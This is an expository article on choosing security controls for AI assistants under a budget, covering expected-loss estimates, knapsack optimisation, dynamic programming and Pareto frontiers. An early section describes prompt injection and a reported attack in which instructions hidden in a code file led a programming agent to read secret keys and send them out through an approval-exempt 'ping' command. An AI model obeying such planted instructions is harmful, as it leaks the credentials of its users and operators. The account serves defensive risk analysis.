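# Choosing security controls for AI deployments under a budget: knapsack models, Pareto frontiers and their limits

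## The choice of safeguards and the argument for optimising it

Security portfolio selection is the problem of choosing the set of protective measures that reduces risk the most within a limited budget. Researchers have worked on it for ordinary computer systems since at least the early 2000s. It now arises for AI systems too, because security bodies have published catalogues of hundreds of measures and few organisations can afford them all. The older mathematical methods are easy to apply to AI systems, but they rely on assumptions about how security measures behave, and an "optimal" selection is only as reliable as those assumptions.

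### A company assistant and its safeguards

A company might run an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. The model answers customers and proposes actions, drawing on a document store of contracts, manuals and support tickets. A gateway passes each proposed action to the tools or refuses it. The tools are ordinary programs that search the customer database, issue refunds or send emails, and they use credentials (passwords and access keys) to operate on company systems. Logs record the traffic.

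A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developer or operator has forbidden. Prompt injection is less direct. An attacker plants text in something the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. In the threat model of *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, the attacker's text arrives through documentation, tickets and tool responses, all of which an assistant has to read to do its work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack of this type on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A prompt hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read secret keys and send them out with "ping", a network command that looks harmless. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but "ping" was exempt.

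The company can respond with several kinds of safeguard. Access control is a set of rules about which person or program may read or do what. A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as allowed or harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested one with eight billion parameters, trained only for this task. An LLM judge is a general language model used to decide whether a proposed action is safe. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) reports that operators turn an ordinary model into such a judge mainly by writing instructions for it, without retraining. A rule layer is a fixed set of hand-written patterns that block or allow actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied one with 174 patterns, each of which returns allow, warn, block or review by a person. A sandbox is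 a closed-off environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the system.

These act in different places:

| Part of the assistant | What can go wrong | Controls that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A jailbreak draws out forbidden content | Guard model on prompts and replies |
| Document store | The assistant shows a record to someone with no right to it; a file contains planted instructions | Access control; redaction of personal data; quarantine of suspect content |
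| Gateway | A harmful action goes through | Rule layer; LLM judge; human approval |
| Tools | A command damages files or sends data out | Sandbox; limits on network access |
| Credentials | A stolen or over-powerful key opens other systems | Keys that work for one target only |
| Logs | An intruder alters the record, or nobody reads it | Tamper-evident logs; monitoring |

The position of a control matters as much as its quality. A gateway cannot stop an action that reaches the target by another route, so *KedgeFlow* requires the operator to find and restrict every direct connection, remote session and inherited key. *SerenAI* (2026), which covers a document-reading assistant, adds the search index, the model's standing instructions and the tools' permissions to the list of things to protect.

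### Expected loss and residual risk

A control, or safeguard, is a measure that lowers the chance or the harm of a security failure. The menu is the finite list of controls an organisation can choose from, with the cost of each, and the portfolio is the set it chooses. Expected loss is the probability of each possible incident times its damage, summed over all incidents. Residual risk is the risk that remains once a portfolio is in place.

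Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, give figures for a small version of the company's assistant. They loaded a document store with 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, connected it to a small open model, and attacked it with Garak, a program that sends adversarial prompts automatically. All 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded. To avoid treating a finite test as certainty, they estimated the probability of success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), which gives 51/52, or about 0.98. For the damage they took a minimum of $5,000, a most likely value of $50,000 and a maximum of $500,000. With the triangular distribution they used, the mean is the average of those three numbers, $185,000. The expected loss from one attempt is therefore

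0.98 × $185,000 ≈ $181,000.

Four other kinds of attack bring the total expected loss to $313,712. With access control in place, none of the 50 attempts on personal data succeeded, the estimated probability of success fell to 1/52, and the total expected loss fell to $18,966, which is the residual risk of a portfolio with only that control. This figure is too low for a real deployment, because the researchers modelled access control by making the personal records inaccessible, while a real policy sometimes grants access to the wrong person.

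They assumed that every control costs $30,000 a year. Access control then saves about $295,000 for $30,000. An expected loss has to cover the same period as the cost it is compared with, so this comparison holds only if the company faces one round of these attacks each year. If it faced one round in ten years, the control would save about $29,500 a year, slightly less than it costs.

The same numbers show why controls should be chosen as a set rather than on their individual merits. Redaction, which strips names and numbers from documents before the model reads them, cut the expected loss to $134,425 when used alone, a saving of nearly $180,000. Once access control is in place, only $18,966 of expected loss remains, so on these figures no second control priced at $30,000 can be worth buying, however well it works. A control's marginal value is the reduction in risk it adds to the controls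 already chosen, and this can be far smaller than the reduction it achieves alone.

### How long the menus are

Moulton and colleagues compared three controls, but in practice organisations have many more to choose from. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) report in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 7,700 recommendations from 52 guidance documents on AI and condensed them to 258. For each practice, their guide sets out what to do, when, where in the organisation, by whom, how and why, but not how much it costs.

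In February 2026, the research institute RAND published a catalogue aimed more squarely at security, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). The guide covers an AI system from design to daily operation, and an accompanying tool suggests controls based on the user's answers. For the operating phase alone, the guide lists 23 controls for AI built into internal products and 28 for AI built into external ones. Each row names the threats that the control addresses and gives a reason for adopting it, but there is no column for cost or measured effect. One row recommends capping the number of requests from a single source, and another recommends replacing the deployed model with a less capable one. The two entries have the same form, although the first is a matter of configuration and the second could make the company lose its product.

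RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks its controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, and offers the ranking as a starting point. This method favours controls that address many threats, so one that slightly hinders eight threats can rank above one that stops a single threat completely. The ranking also doesn't account for what the controls higher on the list have already achieved.

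The AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, is longer still. Its first edition had 243 control objectives; the current one, which Bregkou (2026) introduced in July in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, has 247 in 18 domains. The spreadsheet fields that Bregkou names cover each control's type, owner, relevance, life-cycle stage and related threats but, again, not its cost or measured effect. The grouping of controls also makes the matrix harder to use in calculations. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, points out that it sorts controls by subject, such as model development or governance, and not by whether they prevent losses, detect them or support decisions. A policy on the security of training systems may therefore sit beside a lock on those systems, though only the lock stops an intruder. Voicu had a language model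 re-sort 20 of the controls by function. In a test with pairs of similarly worded descriptions, the model distinguished controls that assess a threat from controls that resist one in only three of eight pairs.

On 27 July, the Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) released its *AI Security Guidance Workbook*, a spreadsheet that applies the organisation's general security controls to language models, agents and the connections between agents and tools. Teams can use it to assign controls to particular systems, name the people responsible and track progress. The announcement includes no prices or test results.

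The catalogues help organisations avoid overlooking controls, but they were never meant as inputs to an optimisation. They could hardly list prices, since these differ between companies. An organisation that wants to calculate its best portfolio therefore has to supply both the costs and the effects itself, for a great many combinations. With 28 controls, each adopted or not, there are about 268 million possible portfolios.

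### What a control costs

The price of buying or building a control is the easiest cost to find. Controls often take more staff time than they appear to, because many create work for people. RAND's list includes quarterly security audits, and filters that can defer to a human create a queue of cases to review. Of 560 harmful actions in Yang's test, one LLM judge referred 47 for human review and the rule layer referred three.

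Guard models and judges also need computing power, and they make the user wait. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard model with four billion parameters, deliberately kept small because filters in live services must meet strict limits on delay. The models it was compared with had 20 to 26 billion parameters and used more memory. Such quantities can be combined without first being converted into money. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026), which selects safeguards for networks of connected devices, expresses each safeguard's processor time, memory, delay and energy as shares of what is available, then adds the weighted shares.

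Safeguards can also turn away legitimate customers. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter in front of a small language model. The number of harmful prompts answered fell from 527 to 17 out of 720, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250 (1.2% to 10.8%). The safe prompts came from a benchmark of harmless questions with alarming wording, so ordinary customers would probably meet fewer refusals. Combining safeguards can make the problem much worse. The seven that Alotaibi and Ahmed combined refused 83% of benign prompts, which would lead a company to switch the assistant off.

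Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best security investment never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss it protects against. This limits the total budget but does not determine which controls to buy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to controls on AI agents. For the test assistant, with its expected loss of $313,712, the limit would be about $115,000 a year, again assuming one round of attacks a year.

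### The argument for an optimal portfolio

The case for answering that question by calculation can be set out in six premises.

1. The organisation knows the menu and the cost of every control on it.
2. It can compute the risk reduction of any set of controls from facts about the members of the set.
3. Safeguards fail independently of one another.
4. The organisation knows the relevant probabilities.
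5. Attackers do not respond to the controls it chooses.
6. It can compare the various harms and costs with one another.

If all six hold, some affordable portfolio has the lowest expected loss, or several tie for it, and the organisation can find one by calculation. For controls that lower the chance of an incident, the quantity to minimise is

L(S) = Σᵢ aᵢ × dᵢ × ∏ mᵢ(c).

Here S is the portfolio and the sum runs over the possible incidents i. The chance of incident i without any controls is aᵢ, and its damage is dᵢ. The miss rate mᵢ(c) is the share of cases of incident i that control c lets through, and the product runs over the controls in S.

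Premise 1 determines what S can be. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) gives a typical formulation, in which the defender picks an implementation level for each control, each level has a direct cost, and a budget limits the selection. This makes the choice a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable load within a weight limit.

That paper defines expected damage for a whole set of controls, so every set needs a value. Premise 2 makes this feasible. Three controls can form eight sets, and Moulton and colleagues tested four of them: no control, and each control alone. With 28 controls, the premise reduces the number of tests from hundreds of millions to 28 for each kind of incident.

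The rule for combining the results comes from premise 3. Two safeguards fail independently when a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, and their miss rates then multiply. Yang illustrates this with a rule layer that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a judge that misses 10.5%, which together should miss about 1.4%. The same rule gives an estimate for combining access control with redaction in the test assistant, a pair the researchers did not try. Each alone cut the estimated chance of a leak from 51/52 to 1/52, a miss rate of 1/51, so together they would leave an expected loss of about $70 from leaked personal data.

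Premise 4 replaces the letters with numbers from tests made before the company buys anything. Premise 5 lets the company keep using those numbers afterwards, because it assumes that aᵢ and mᵢ(c) stay the same whatever S is. This assumption is explicit in some models. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020) uses game theory to find candidate plans against an attacker, then selects among them with a knapsack calculation that leaves out the attacker's strategies.

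Premise 6 defines "best". Moulton and colleagues express every harm in dollars, so any two portfolios can be ranked. Refused customers are harder to put a dollar value on. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a tiered version of their filter, which checked the model's reply in uncertain cases. The tiered version allowed 40 answers to harmful prompts and refused 10 safe prompts, while the plain filter allowed 17 and refused 27. A company can choose between the two if it can say how many refused customers are as bad as one harmful answer. Without such a rate, neither version beats the other. Tuning the tiered version's thresholds reduced its answers to harmful prompts without increasing its refusals of safe ones, so the tuned version is better than the untuned one whatever the rate. The Pareto frontier is the set of portfolios that no alternative beats in this way, by being at least as good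 in every respect and better in at least one.

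## Choosing controls under a budget: the knapsack problem

Suppose that each control i on a menu of n has a cost cᵢ and a value vᵢ, the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. Let xᵢ be 1 if the organisation adopts control i and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget B, the organisation has to

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

The organisation wants the greatest total value at a total cost of at most B. This is called the 0-1 knapsack problem because each control is either adopted in full or not at all. Adding up the values assumes that a control is worth the same whatever else the organisation has bought, which was not true of access control and redaction in the test assistant.

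An organisation may instead start from a target, for instance when its board demands that expected loss fall by at least T. It then has to

minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ ≥ T.

This mirror image goes by the name of knapsack cover in *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018).

Ranking controls by value per unit of cost and buying from the top can miss the best combination, because the ranking doesn't account for money left unspent. Suppose an organisation has a budget of 10 and three controls to choose from. A costs 6 and is worth 30, while B and C cost 5 and are worth 24 each. A ranks first, with a value of 5 per unit of cost against 4.8 for B and C. But buying A leaves 4, which is too little for either of the others, so the total value is 30. Buying B and C instead uses the whole budget and gives a total value of 48.

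The cheapest way to reach a target of 45 is also B and C, at a cost of 10. For a target of 50, the cheapest choice is A with either B or C, which costs 11 and is worth 54. Ranking fails here too, because for the target of 45 it selects A and then B, which cost 11 instead of 10.

Solving the budget problem for every possible budget also solves the target problem. The best value is 0 for budgets below 5, 24 from 5, 30 from 6, 48 from 10, 54 from 11 and 78 from 16, which is enough to pay for all three controls. The cheapest way to reach a target is the best portfolio at the lowest budget whose best value meets it. If a cheaper portfolio met the target, the best value at that lower budget would have met it too. Subtracting each best value from the initial expected loss gives a cost-risk curve. If the initial loss is 100, spending 10 leaves 52 and spending 11 leaves 46. An organisation can compute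 this curve before it sets its budget and see, for example, that going from 11 to 15 would not reduce the expected loss any further.

### Dynamic programming

Three controls give eight possible portfolios, few enough to check by hand. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of language models as security decision-makers, gives an example with four controls, of which the defender can afford two, and finds the best pair by trying every pair. Each additional control doubles the number of portfolios, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

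Dynamic programming solves small versions of the problem first and reuses the answers. Let V(j, b) be the greatest value obtainable from the first j controls with budget b. Then

V(j, b) = max { V(j − 1, b), vⱼ + V(j − 1, b − cⱼ) }.

The term on the left leaves control j out. The term on the right buys it and spends the remaining money as well as possible on the earlier controls; it applies only if b covers cⱼ. For the three controls, the formula gives this table:

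| Controls considered | Budget 0–4 | 5 | 6–9 | 10 | 11–15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A, B | 0 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 54 | 54 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 24 | 30 | 48 | 54 | 78 |

In the middle row, a budget of 5 buys B. From 6 to 10, the organisation can buy A or B but not both, and A is worth more. From 11, it can buy both. In the bottom row, at a budget of 10, leaving C out gives 30. Buying C adds 24 and leaves 5, for which the row above shows another 24, so the total is 48. Working backwards from that total gives the portfolio. The 48 came from buying C with 5 left over, and the 24 at a budget of 5 came from buying B, so the portfolio is B and C.

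Nemhauser and Ullmann published a version in 1969 that needs no columns for budgets. Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, describes it using a list of cost and value pairs. The list starts with (0, 0), the empty portfolio. For each control in turn, the method copies the list, adds the control's cost and value to every pair in the copy, merges the two lists and removes any pair that costs at least as much as another without being worth more.

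- After A: (0, 0), (6, 30).
- After B: (0, 0), (5, 24), (6, 30), (11, 54).
- After C: (0, 0), (5, 24), (6, 30), (10, 48), (11, 54), (16, 78).

The pairs left on the final list make up the whole curve. Striking out a pair is safe because any control added later would improve the better portfolio by as much as the inferior one, at the same price.

### Why "NP-hard" is seldom an obstacle

The knapsack problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of the input, and finding one would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems that have no known fast solution. NP-hardness describes the worst instances, so the problem may still be easy for a particular menu of controls.

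Dynamic programming does not contradict the hardness result, because that result measures the length of the input in digits, while the dynamic programming table grows with the size of the budget itself. The table has a row for each control and a column for each possible budget. With the 247 controls of the AI Controls Matrix and a budget of $1 million in steps of $1,000, it has about 247,000 entries, which a computer can handle easily. Writing the same budget in cents adds only five digits, but the table grows to about 25 billion entries. Few organisations know the cost of a control to within $1,000, so rounding to that step loses little.

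The list method takes longer when more portfolios lie on the curve. If each of n controls costs twice as much as the one before and its value equals its cost, no portfolio beats any other and the list contains all 2ⁿ of them. Röglin shows that a little randomness in the costs removes this worst case. If the costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each falls at random in an interval of width 1/φ, independently of the others, the expected number of portfolios on the curve is at most n²φ + 1, whatever the values of the controls. For 28 controls and intervals of width 0.1, this expected number is at most 7,841, out of 268 million possible portfolios.

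The list can still grow much longer partway through, even when the final curve is short. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, looked for such cases with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. They used it to find a menu on which an intermediate list was 647 times as long as the final one, then generalised this into a family of menus on which the ratio grows faster than any polynomial. They had to construct these menus deliberately, and they note that the curve is often short in applications.

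Tests of specialised software support this. Da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery (2026), in *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems*, compared their new solver with COMBO, the fastest since 1999, on 31,800 standard instances with 20 to 10,000 items. Both solved every instance within the 20-minute limit, with geometric mean times below a millisecond. A newer collection of 3,240 instances is much harder because its items have nearly equal ratios of value to cost. In earlier tests by other researchers, 263 of these remained unsolved after two hours, all with a capacity of 10¹⁰. That capacity is equivalent to a security budget of $100 million counted in cents.

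### How badly ranking can fail

A small change to the ranking rule guarantees a result worth at least half the optimum. The organisation works out the ranked portfolio, compares it with the single most valuable control it can afford, and takes whichever is worth more.

To see why, suppose the organisation discards every control that costs more than the whole budget, ranks the rest by value per unit of cost, and buys from the top until some control k does not fit. Let P be the value bought so far. (If everything fits, the ranked portfolio is already optimal.) If the organisation could buy fractions of controls, its best plan would be to follow the ranking and spend the last of the money on part of k, since every unit of money would then go where it buys the most. This plan is worth less than P + vₖ. Being able to buy fractions cannot lower the best attainable value, so the true optimum is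 also less than P + vₖ. The ranked portfolio is worth at least P and the best single control at least vₖ, so the better of the two is worth at least half the optimum.

The fractional plan also gives a quick check on any portfolio, because no affordable portfolio can be worth more. In the example, the fractional plan buys A and four-fifths of B, for a total value of 30 + 19.2 = 49.2. The portfolio of B and C, worth 48, is therefore at most 1.2 below the best affordable one.

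Without the comparison with the best single control, ranking has no guarantee. Suppose the budget is 100, one control costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 100 and is worth 100. Ranking selects the small control first, which leaves too little budget for the large one, so the total value is 2 instead of 100.

The guarantee of at least half the optimum applies to the reduction in risk, so the remaining risk can be more than double the minimum. If the expected loss is 100 and the best portfolio removes 90, a portfolio that removes half as much leaves 55 instead of 10.

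Ranking works well when each control takes up a small share of the budget, because it loses at most the value of the one control that did not fit. When all controls cost the same, as in the study by Moulton and colleagues, ranking finds the best set as long as the controls' values add up.

### Controls with several levels

Many controls come in degrees. A company can review its logs monthly or daily, and it can have a judge check refunds only or every proposed action. In the multiple-choice knapsack problem, each level l of control j has its own cost cⱼₗ and value vⱼₗ, and its own variable xⱼₗ, which is 0 or 1. The budget applies as before, with one further condition for each control:

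xⱼ₁ + xⱼ₂ + … ≤ 1.

Suppose that A also comes in a light version that costs 5 and is worth 27. With a budget of 10, the best choice is now light A with B, worth 51. With a budget of 11, the best choice is full A with B or C, worth 54. Without the extra condition that at most one version of each control can be bought, the calculation would select both versions of A for a supposed value of 57, counting much of the same protection twice. Dynamic programming needs only a small change to include this condition. At each control, it compares leaving the control out with buying each of its levels.

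Security researchers have used this form for a decade. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* treats the damage to each target as a separate objective. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) adds a level 0 for controls that the organisation does not implement, so every control has exactly one level. Both papers combine the knapsack with game theory.

A solver can return a single plan even when several are equally good. In *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users*, four plans tied for the best result, and the solver returned the first. It recommended the same two controls, each at its lowest level, for budgets of 40 and 100. A hospital that saw only this recommendation would not know that it could choose among the tied plans on other grounds, such as the demands on its staff.

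### Expected loss, insurance and the point at which to stop

The expected loss L(S) multiplies miss rates, whereas a knapsack adds values. *Selecting optimal subset of security controls* (Yevseyeva, Basto-Fernandes and colleagues, 2015) handles this by raising each control's miss rate to the power x, where x is 1 if the organisation adopts the control and 0 if it does not. When there is only one kind of incident, logarithms turn the product into a sum. The miss rates of 13.4% and 10.5% in Yang's illustration become values of 0.87 and 0.98 (the base-10 logarithms of 1/0.134 and 1/0.105), which add up to 1.85, or a joint miss rate of about 1.4%. This no longer works with several kinds of incident, because the expected loss is then a sum of products.

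Uuganbayar, Yautsiukhin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation of cyber insurance coverage with selection of cost effective security controls*, address several threats. They also object to the fixed budget, because a plain knapsack model adds controls as long as money remains, even when a control costs more than it saves. Their method minimises the sum of the controls' cost and the remaining expected loss.

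In the model, insurers compete until the premium equals the expected loss they cover. A risk-averse company, which prefers a certain cost to a gamble with the same average cost, then insures all the loss that its controls do not prevent. Its total cost is the cost of the controls plus a premium equal to the expected remaining loss. An uninsured company that cares only about average cost minimises the same sum, so the method works for both.

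The study's smallest example has five threats and eight controls. The best portfolio has five of those controls and costs 760. On these inputs, adding a sixth control that costs 280 would reduce the expected loss by only about 261, so the method leaves it out even if the company has the money.

Having several threats also complicates the dynamic programming. Suppose that two threats would each cause a loss of 100. Portfolio Q lets through 10% of the first and 90% of the second, for an expected loss of 100. Portfolio R lets through 60% of each, for an expected loss of 120. If the company adds a control that stops 90% of the first threat but none of the second, the expected loss falls to 91 with Q and to 66 with R. A table that kept only the best portfolio for each budget would have discarded R before considering this control.

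The researchers therefore keep every portfolio that no other matches or beats on all threats. To shorten the list, they compare two portfolios under the conditions least favourable to the one with the lower overall risk. They assume that all the remaining controls will act on the threats where it does better, which reduces its advantage, and that none will act on the threats where it does worse. If its overall risk is still lower, the method drops the other portfolio, because its risk would stay higher whichever controls were added.

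They compared this exact method with two quicker ones on randomly generated menus. Their greedy method starts with every control and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the total bill the most. The genetic algorithm starts with random portfolios, recombines and alters them over many rounds, and keeps the best. Some of the results (lower is better) were:

| Menu | Exact method | Greedy method | Genetic algorithm |
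|---|---|---|---|
| 20 controls, 5 threats | 800.2 in 0.1 s | 914.3 in 0.01 s | 800.2 in 2.8 s |
| 20 controls, 50 threats | 1,638.9 in 272 s | 1,638.9 in 0.02 s | 1,638.9 in 16 s |
| 100 controls, 10 threats | 468.1 in 101 s | 488.3 in 0.5 s | 468.1 in 5.6 s |
| 400 controls, 5 threats | 322.3 in 77 s | 363.7 in 23 s | 322.3 in 10 s |

The greedy method missed the optimum in four of the nine tests with 20 controls. Having more controls to choose from could also make its result worse. With five threats, its result rose from 337.9 to 363.7 (lower is better) as the number of available controls grew from 300 to 400, while the optimum stayed at 322.3.

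The genetic algorithm did better, but on menus too large for the exact method, Uuganbayar and colleagues judged its accuracy against its own most frequent answer. With a small population, few rounds and 50 similarly priced controls, it found the best-known portfolio in only three of ten runs, though its worst result was about 5% off. Similar prices also slowed the exact method. With 30 controls and 10 threats, it took 1.2 seconds when prices ranged from 80 to 400 and 133 seconds when they ranged from 80 to 120. They recommend the exact method for about 10 to 40 controls and 10 threats, and the genetic algorithm for whole catalogues.

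The calculation assumes that controls work independently, but the researchers acknowledge that a security audit may require logging and that encryption may make an audit less effective. They also acknowledge that the probabilities and losses the calculation needs are hard to find, and they hope insurers will collect the data.

### Deriving values from what depends on what

Shahpasand, Shajari and colleagues (2015), in *A comprehensive security control selection model for inter-dependent organizational assets structure*, address the question of where a control's value comes from. They draw a graph of an organisation's assets in which, for example, a web shop depends on a database, and each link has a weight for how much of a failure carries over. An attack graph, a diagram of the steps by which an attacker can reach a target, supplies the probabilities. The damage from an attack step includes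 the harm that spreads to dependent assets, and the risk is this damage times the probability of the step. For a flaw in the database software of an imaginary firm, three attack paths contribute

3.79 × 0.648 + 2.50 × 0.627 + 5.51 × 0.656 ≈ 7.64,

or about $7,640 a year. A control's value is the part of such risks that it prevents.

The firm faces a total risk of about $49,750 a year and can choose from twelve controls. Dynamic programming gave a portfolio for each of 13 budgets, including these:

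| Cost of portfolio | Risk removed per year |
|---|---|
| $70 | $18,462 |
| $270 | $32,441 |
| $2,443 | $41,645 |
| $6,943 | $43,282 |
| $9,543 | $43,293 |
| $11,443 (all twelve) | $43,362 |

Three controls costing $270 achieve three-quarters of the risk reduction of all twelve. Increasing spending from $6,943 to $9,543 removes only another $11 of risk, which is the behaviour Uuganbayar and colleagues criticise. If costs and risks both cover one year, the $2,443 portfolio leaves the firm better off than any of the other twelve portfolios, yet with a budget of $10,000 the knapsack model selects one that costs $7,100 more.

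Shahpasand and colleagues call their solutions exact, but their method does not guarantee this. In their model, a control's value depends on the controls already chosen, but their table keeps only one portfolio for each budget, so it can discard the better one, as with Q and R. The calculation also excludes policies, inventories and staff training because these controls stop no attack directly. The organisation adopts them in advance and subtracts their cost from the budget.

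They then applied the model to a real organisation with 12 servers and more than 1,000 workstations, choosing from 20 widely recommended controls. A $9,850 portfolio removed 40% of the estimated risk, and an $18,300 one removed 70%. They based the controls' effects on a chart by the telecoms company Verizon that shows which controls act on which threats, but not how strongly.

The researchers say the main limitation of their model is the difficulty of estimating effectiveness, since organisations with little experience have to rely on other people's reports and simulations. *Structured but Fragile* treats exact effectiveness as infeasible to determine and uses invented figures for its example. Errors in these estimates can easily matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the insurance study's comparisons, the greedy result was never more than about 18% above the best known, but if a control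 stops 80% of attacks instead of the estimated 90%, twice as many get through.

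## Pareto frontiers: trading risk against several kinds of cost

A knapsack calculation has one budget and one measure of benefit, but the company with the assistant also has to weigh delays, worse answers and refused customers. It could convert everything into dollars before calculating, or it could keep the quantities separate, work out which portfolios are worth considering, and choose among those.

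### Dominance

Suppose that a portfolio x has m objectives f₁(x), …, fₘ(x), such as cost, expected loss and the share of customers refused, and that lower is better for each. By the definition that Emmerich and Deutz (2018) give in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, x dominates another portfolio y if

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one i.

The Pareto frontier is the set of portfolios that no other portfolio dominates. The cost-risk curve of a knapsack problem is a Pareto frontier with two objectives.

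Even people with different priorities can agree to discard a dominated portfolio, but the frontier can still contain poor choices. If every control costs something, buying nothing is always on the frontier, however high its expected loss, because every other portfolio costs more.

### Two ways to compute a frontier

The older method gives each objective a positive weight and solves

minimise w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x).

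*ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for multi-objective problems, credits the weighted-sum method to Zadeh in 1963. With only cost and risk, choosing the weights amounts to deciding how many units of risk one unit of cost is worth. The portfolio with the smallest weighted sum always lies on the frontier, since any portfolio that dominated it would have a smaller sum. Solving again with other weights can give other portfolios.

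The second method, known as the epsilon-constraint method, minimises one objective and sets limits on the rest:

minimise fⱼ(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ for every other i.

A budget is a limit of this type. To trace a frontier of cost and risk, the organisation first finds the portfolio with the lowest risk at any cost. It then finds the lowest-risk portfolio that costs less than that one, and repeats until no cheaper portfolio exists. When several portfolios tie for the lowest risk, it has to take the cheapest, because that one dominates the others. With three objectives it has to try many pairs of limits, so the number of calculations grows quickly.

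### Portfolios that no price selects

The two methods can give different frontiers. For example, three portfolios have (cost, risk) of (0, 10), (5, 6) and (10, 0), and none dominates another. If each unit of cost counts as p units of risk, their totals are 10, 6 + 5p and 10p. The middle portfolio beats the first only if p is below 0.8 and the third only if p is above 1.2, so it never has the lowest total. The third has the lowest total when p is below 1, and the first does when p is above 1. With a budget of 5, however, the middle portfolio is the lowest-risk option.

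A straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0) passes through (5, 5), and the middle portfolio lies just above it. Weighted sums can select only portfolios on the lower edge of the shape formed by joining portfolios with straight lines. *ParetoChat* calls these portfolios "supported" and the rest "unsupported", which are the standard terms. Unsupported portfolios can be the majority when the choices are all-or-nothing, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019).

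In the knapsack example with controls A, B and C, the frontier has two points that no weighted sum selects. Written as (cost, remaining loss), with an initial loss of 100, the frontier is (0, 100), (5, 76), (6, 70), (10, 52), (11, 46) and (16, 22). If one unit of cost counts as more than 5 units of loss, the weighted sum selects no controls. It selects A if the weight is between 4.8 and 5, and all three controls if it is below 4.8. At exactly 4.8, A alone, A with B, and all three controls tie. No weight selects (5, 76) or (10, 52), although the latter, B with C, is the best portfolio for a budget of 10.

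Combining cost and risk into a weighted score can therefore exclude good portfolios before a decision-maker sees them, whatever weights are used. This does no harm if the company would trade cost against risk at the same rate at every level of spending. At a rate of 1, the middle portfolio has a total of 11 and the other two have 10. The exclusion matters when the rate isn't constant, for instance when the company cannot raise more than 5.

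The problem comes from adding the objectives, and some other single scores avoid it. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) lists Tchebycheff scalarisation and the epsilon-constraint method as usual ways to find the whole frontier. Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point on any objective. With equal weights and an ideal of (0, 0), the largest distances in the example are 10, 6 and 10, so the method selects the middle portfolio.

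The Sharpe ratio, a score borrowed from finance, can never select an unsupported portfolio, a limit it shares with the weighted sum. The ratio is the average return above a baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the return. *Two-stage Security Controls Selection* (Yevseyeva, Basto-Fernandes and colleagues, 2016) treats controls as investments whose return is the loss they prevent. It uses the ratio to pick a point on the frontier of return and risk, and managers then set the budget by comparing ratios across budget sizes. If the highest ratio is k, no portfolio's average return exceeds the baseline by more than k times its standard deviation. The portfolio with the highest ratio therefore also maximises average return minus k times standard deviation, which is a weighted sum.

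The ratio also leaves out scale. A control that prevents $1,000 of loss on average, with a standard deviation of $500, has a ratio of 2, while one that prevents $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000, has a ratio of 1. An investor could make up for the first option's small size by putting more money into it, but a company gains nothing from buying the same access control a hundred times.

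### Direct cost, indirect cost and risk

Khouzani, Malacaria and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Numerical Frameworks for Multi-Objective Cyber Security Planning*, treat three objectives separately: direct cost in money, indirect cost such as lost performance and staff annoyance, and security risk. They argue that the three are hard to convert into one another. A company pays for a control now and with certainty, while a breach may never happen, and the annoyance of a strict password policy has no obvious price. They also doubt that managers can state their preferences in advance. Even a company very concerned about security might accept slightly more risk if the saving were large enough.

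In their case study, two controls with the same direct cost have very different indirect costs. Daily automated patching and the highest level of website whitelisting, which restricts the sites staff can visit, both have a direct cost of 1.5 on the study's scale, but the indirect cost is 0.25 for patching and 2.25 for whitelisting.

The risk of a plan x is

R(x) = Σᵥ Pᵥ × Sᵥ(x) × λᵥ,

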